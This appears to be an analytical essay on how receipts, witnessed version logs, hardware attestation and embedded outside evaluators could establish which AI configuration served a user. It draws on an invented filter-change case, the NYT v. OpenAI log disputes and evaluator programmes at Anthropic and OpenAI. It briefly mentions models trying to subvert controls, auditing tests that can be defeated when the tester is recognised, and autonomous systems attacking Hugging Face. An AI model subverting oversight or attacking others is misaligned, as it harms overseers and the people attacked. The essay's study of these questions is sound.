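| Which configuration was in force? | The company's word | The one whose hash is on the receipt, if the provider hands over the record | Record 42, as the provider described it | Record 42, with proof for the parts inside the protected hardware |
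| Was it the one evaluated? | The company's word | Only if the safety report gives a hash to compare | No, the report names record 41 | No, with proof if the evaluators' test answers were attested too |
| When did the company change it? | The company's word | Some time between two receipts | The provider logged changes on 1 and 20 March | The same dates, which attested answers can confirm |
| Did others get a different configuration? | The company's word | Only if users compare receipts | Yes, record 42 applied to 5% of users | Yes, and outsiders can check the share |
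| Has anything been deleted? | Nobody outside can tell | This conversation did exist | Missing version records and missing conversations show up | Nothing more |
| Why did the company make the change? | – | – | – | – |
| Was the change safe? | – | – | – | – |
| Did the answer cause the injury? | – | – | – | – |

Company logs are more useful than the table suggests, because a court can order a company to produce them, question its staff under oath and punish it for destroying evidence. But a lawyer has to know what to ask for. If she asks which model answered in March, the provider can truthfully name a model that did not change that month and may never mention the filter experiment.

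The receipt helps the woman most, because it stops the provider from disputing her copy of the answer and contains the hash of record 42. The provider can't hand over record 41 instead, because the hashes would differ. If it claims to have lost record 42, the court will at least know that a record is missing.

The public log adds dates and scope. The witnesses' signatures prove that the entry existed on 1 March, but not that the filter changed that day. Someone could check the 5% figure by collecting receipts from randomly chosen users. If the figure is correct, 59 receipts give a 95% chance of finding at least one under record 42.

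A regulator could use the same entry to warn the people affected. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how security researchers give each publicly disclosed software flaw a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, which leads to a list of the affected versions. A notice about "record 42, 1 to 20 March" would work the same way. The provider could contact the people it had served under that record without alarming everyone who had asked about a medicine.

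Attested serving, the most expensive evidence in the table, could fail to reveal the change in this case. The change was to a filter, so if the provider had attested only the model, the hardware's attestation would be the same before and after 1 March. Attested serving also provides no evidence about deletion, because it covers what the machine loaded, not what the company stored afterwards.

### The rows that stay empty

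Once the provider reveals the threshold behind its commitment, the log might show that the provider raised the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, so that the filter blocked fewer answers. The entry would not show whether the provider wanted fewer needless refusals or more engagement, or whether a doctor on its staff had objected. A court would look for evidence of those things in emails, meeting notes and testimony.

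Records also cannot show that a change was safe, because a provider could log every dangerous change accurately and on time. Bicakci, whose grant-scoring design has the same limit, wants separate audits of the model, checks for bias and human review panels alongside the signatures. In the woman's case, someone would have to ask both configurations medical questions and have pharmacists judge the answers.

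Causation has two links, and the records help with only one, whether the looser filter caused the bad answer. An expert could test this by sending the woman's question 1,000 times to each configuration. If record 41's configuration omitted the warning 20 times and record 42's omitted it 400 times, then about 380 of the 400 bad answers under the looser filter, or 95%, would probably not have happened under the tested one. That would be strong evidence that the change caused the bad answer the woman received.

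The test works only if the provider still has the old weights, prompt and filter. A hash can prove that a saved copy is genuine, but nobody can rebuild a model from its hash, and none of the four levels requires the provider to keep a copy. A rule that required providers to keep only logs would therefore not ensure that the expert has a model to run.

Her doctors would have to judge whether the answer caused the bleeding. They would want to know the doses, her other illnesses and what the package leaflets said.

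### What the New York Times case left to trust

Courts already have to work with the lowest level of evidence. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and ChatGPT's logs could show how often it repeated their articles to users. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

OpenAI offered to search its logs for conversations involving the publishers. Wang rejected the offer and ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The publishers could then run their own searches, which is better than having to trust OpenAI's.

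They still had to trust OpenAI about what went into the sample. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample covers consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, a very small part of the billions OpenAI holds, and excludes deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats. OpenAI also removed personal details, and the firm says it is unclear how thoroughly or effectively it did so.

In March 2026 the case turned to a change in the served configuration, a filter OpenAI had added against repeating protected books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before the filter was added. The date of the filter therefore matters as much as the logs. If OpenAI had introduced it gradually, as the provider in the invented case did, logs from the weeks around the change would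 mix answers produced with and without it. A witnessed version log would have committed OpenAI to an account of the filter's date and scope before anyone had a reason to dispute them.

Testimony did not easily fill the gaps. *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes Wang's finding that a witness OpenAI chose to speak for it was not "sufficiently or properly prepared". She also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of a journal kept by its president, Greg Brockman. A private journal may reveal what executives knew and wanted, which no log of filters and weights would contain.

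In The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026), the publishers went further and asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, alleging that it had violated court orders and failed to preserve logs. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, they allege that OpenAI deleted or substituted millions of the selected logs, replaced conversation identifiers with hashes and made billions of redactions that hid the names of news outlets and authors.

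With a commitment, the court could have checked the claim about substitution mechanically. Suppose OpenAI had published one hash covering every stored conversation, and the court had then drawn the sample at random. The court could have tested each conversation OpenAI produced against the hash, so OpenAI could not have replaced a missing conversation with another.

Redaction complicates this because blacking out a single name changes a conversation's hash. Even two billion redactions would average 100 per conversation, so hardly any conversations would match their original hashes. The remedy is to hash each word or sentence separately, with its own random number, and combine the hashes. A redacted passage would appear only as its hash, and the publishers could confirm that the rest was original.

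The publishers' complaint about hashed identifiers is also a useful warning, because people can't tell which name a hash stands for if they have nothing to compare it with.

The commitment could have shown how many conversations had been deleted, but not whether any deletion was innocent, because a user's ordinary request to erase a chat leaves the same gap as the destruction of evidence. The court would still need to know who deleted what, when and under which policy.

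### People with inside access

Since October 2026, the two largest American AI laboratories have begun letting outside examiners work on their premises. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

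The main evaluator is METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Six of its staff received workspace and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto their reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked under earlier, weaker terms when they assessed the company's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They had only that report to work from, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions.

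METR used the deeper access to reach a finding that outsiders could hardly have reached. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

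In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to reveal this, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is far better than silent editing, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and another expert can't check whether METR drew the right conclusion.

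OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ a good deal:

- **Apollo Research**, a safety laboratory, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.
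- **Transluce**, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.
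- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides a formal "attestation", which here means a statement from the company rather than a signature from a chip. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

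Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

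None of the four assignments would help the woman with the medicines, because OpenAI has focused these first assessments on models during training and internal use, not on what a particular customer received on 3 March.

### How much assurance does an audit give?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing such arrangements. The question of whether the tested system is the one in use arises at every level.

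| Level | Length of the work | How the auditor connects the tested system to the one in use | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Mostly takes the company's statements at face value | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Compares statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Runs continuous, automated checks for drift and undisclosed training | Possibly early 2027 |
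| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Uses tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation, plus unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues made these estimates in January 2026, and for the last two they assumed that large investments would begin soon. Transluce's six weeks fit AAL-1 and Apollo's four months fit AAL-2 if judged only by length, but both have a narrower subject than the scale was designed for.

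At the two lower levels, auditors may catch mistakes and sloppiness but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. For example, the signatures at AAL-2 are tests of a model's answers, and a provider can defeat them if it recognises the tester. Only AAL-4 aims to rule out serious deception, and it needs both cryptographic records and several independent teams with full access to the company.

Some of the paper's dozens of co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce and would gain work if companies adopted its proposals. This is a reason to be cautious about their enthusiasm for auditing, but it also makes their insistence on attestation and tamper-evident logs more persuasive, since people who sell inside access have little reason to exaggerate its limits.

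### Does inside access make cryptographic records unnecessary?

A good examiner could answer most of the lawyer's questions without cryptography. She could open the deployment system, find the filter experiment, read the messages in which engineers argued about it and ask them why they went ahead. She could then fill in the row on motive, which can't be done from logs alone. She could also have the old filter tested. None of this would require new chips or chatbot apps that store receipts.

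Examiners can also see models that the public never has access to. After OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing only the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A public log of served configurations would have missed it for the same reason. Customer receipts would also have missed it, because there were no customers.

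An examiner who arrives in November has to rely on the company's database to learn what happened in March. If somebody has removed record 42, she may never learn that the experiment took place. Her contract also limits which questions she works on and for how long, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. The woman in hospital can't commission METR to look into one conversation, but she would already have a receipt on her phone.

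The two approaches have different weaknesses. If the provider deleted the entry for record 42 after the woman complained, the witnesses' copies would expose the deletion at once, even with no examiner on site. If the provider instead never logged the experiment and kept issuing receipts that pointed to record 41, the log would look complete. An examiner who compared the running filter with the logged one would find the mismatch, and each of those receipts would then be evidence against the provider.

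Inside access can therefore replace the records only if the examiners are always present and the public trusts them completely. The present arrangements, with their pre-approved staff, fixed subjects and redactions, are far from that. Records can't replace the examiners either, because they don't cover the empty rows of the table or anything the provider never logs.

Cryptography could also make the examiners' work easier to check. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public may get a redacted version. Transluce could include a cryptographic commitment to the full report in the public version without revealing OpenAI's secrets. Years later, a court could obtain the committee's copy and check it against the commitment to confirm that nobody had changed it. METR could do the same with the evidence that Anthropic redacted.
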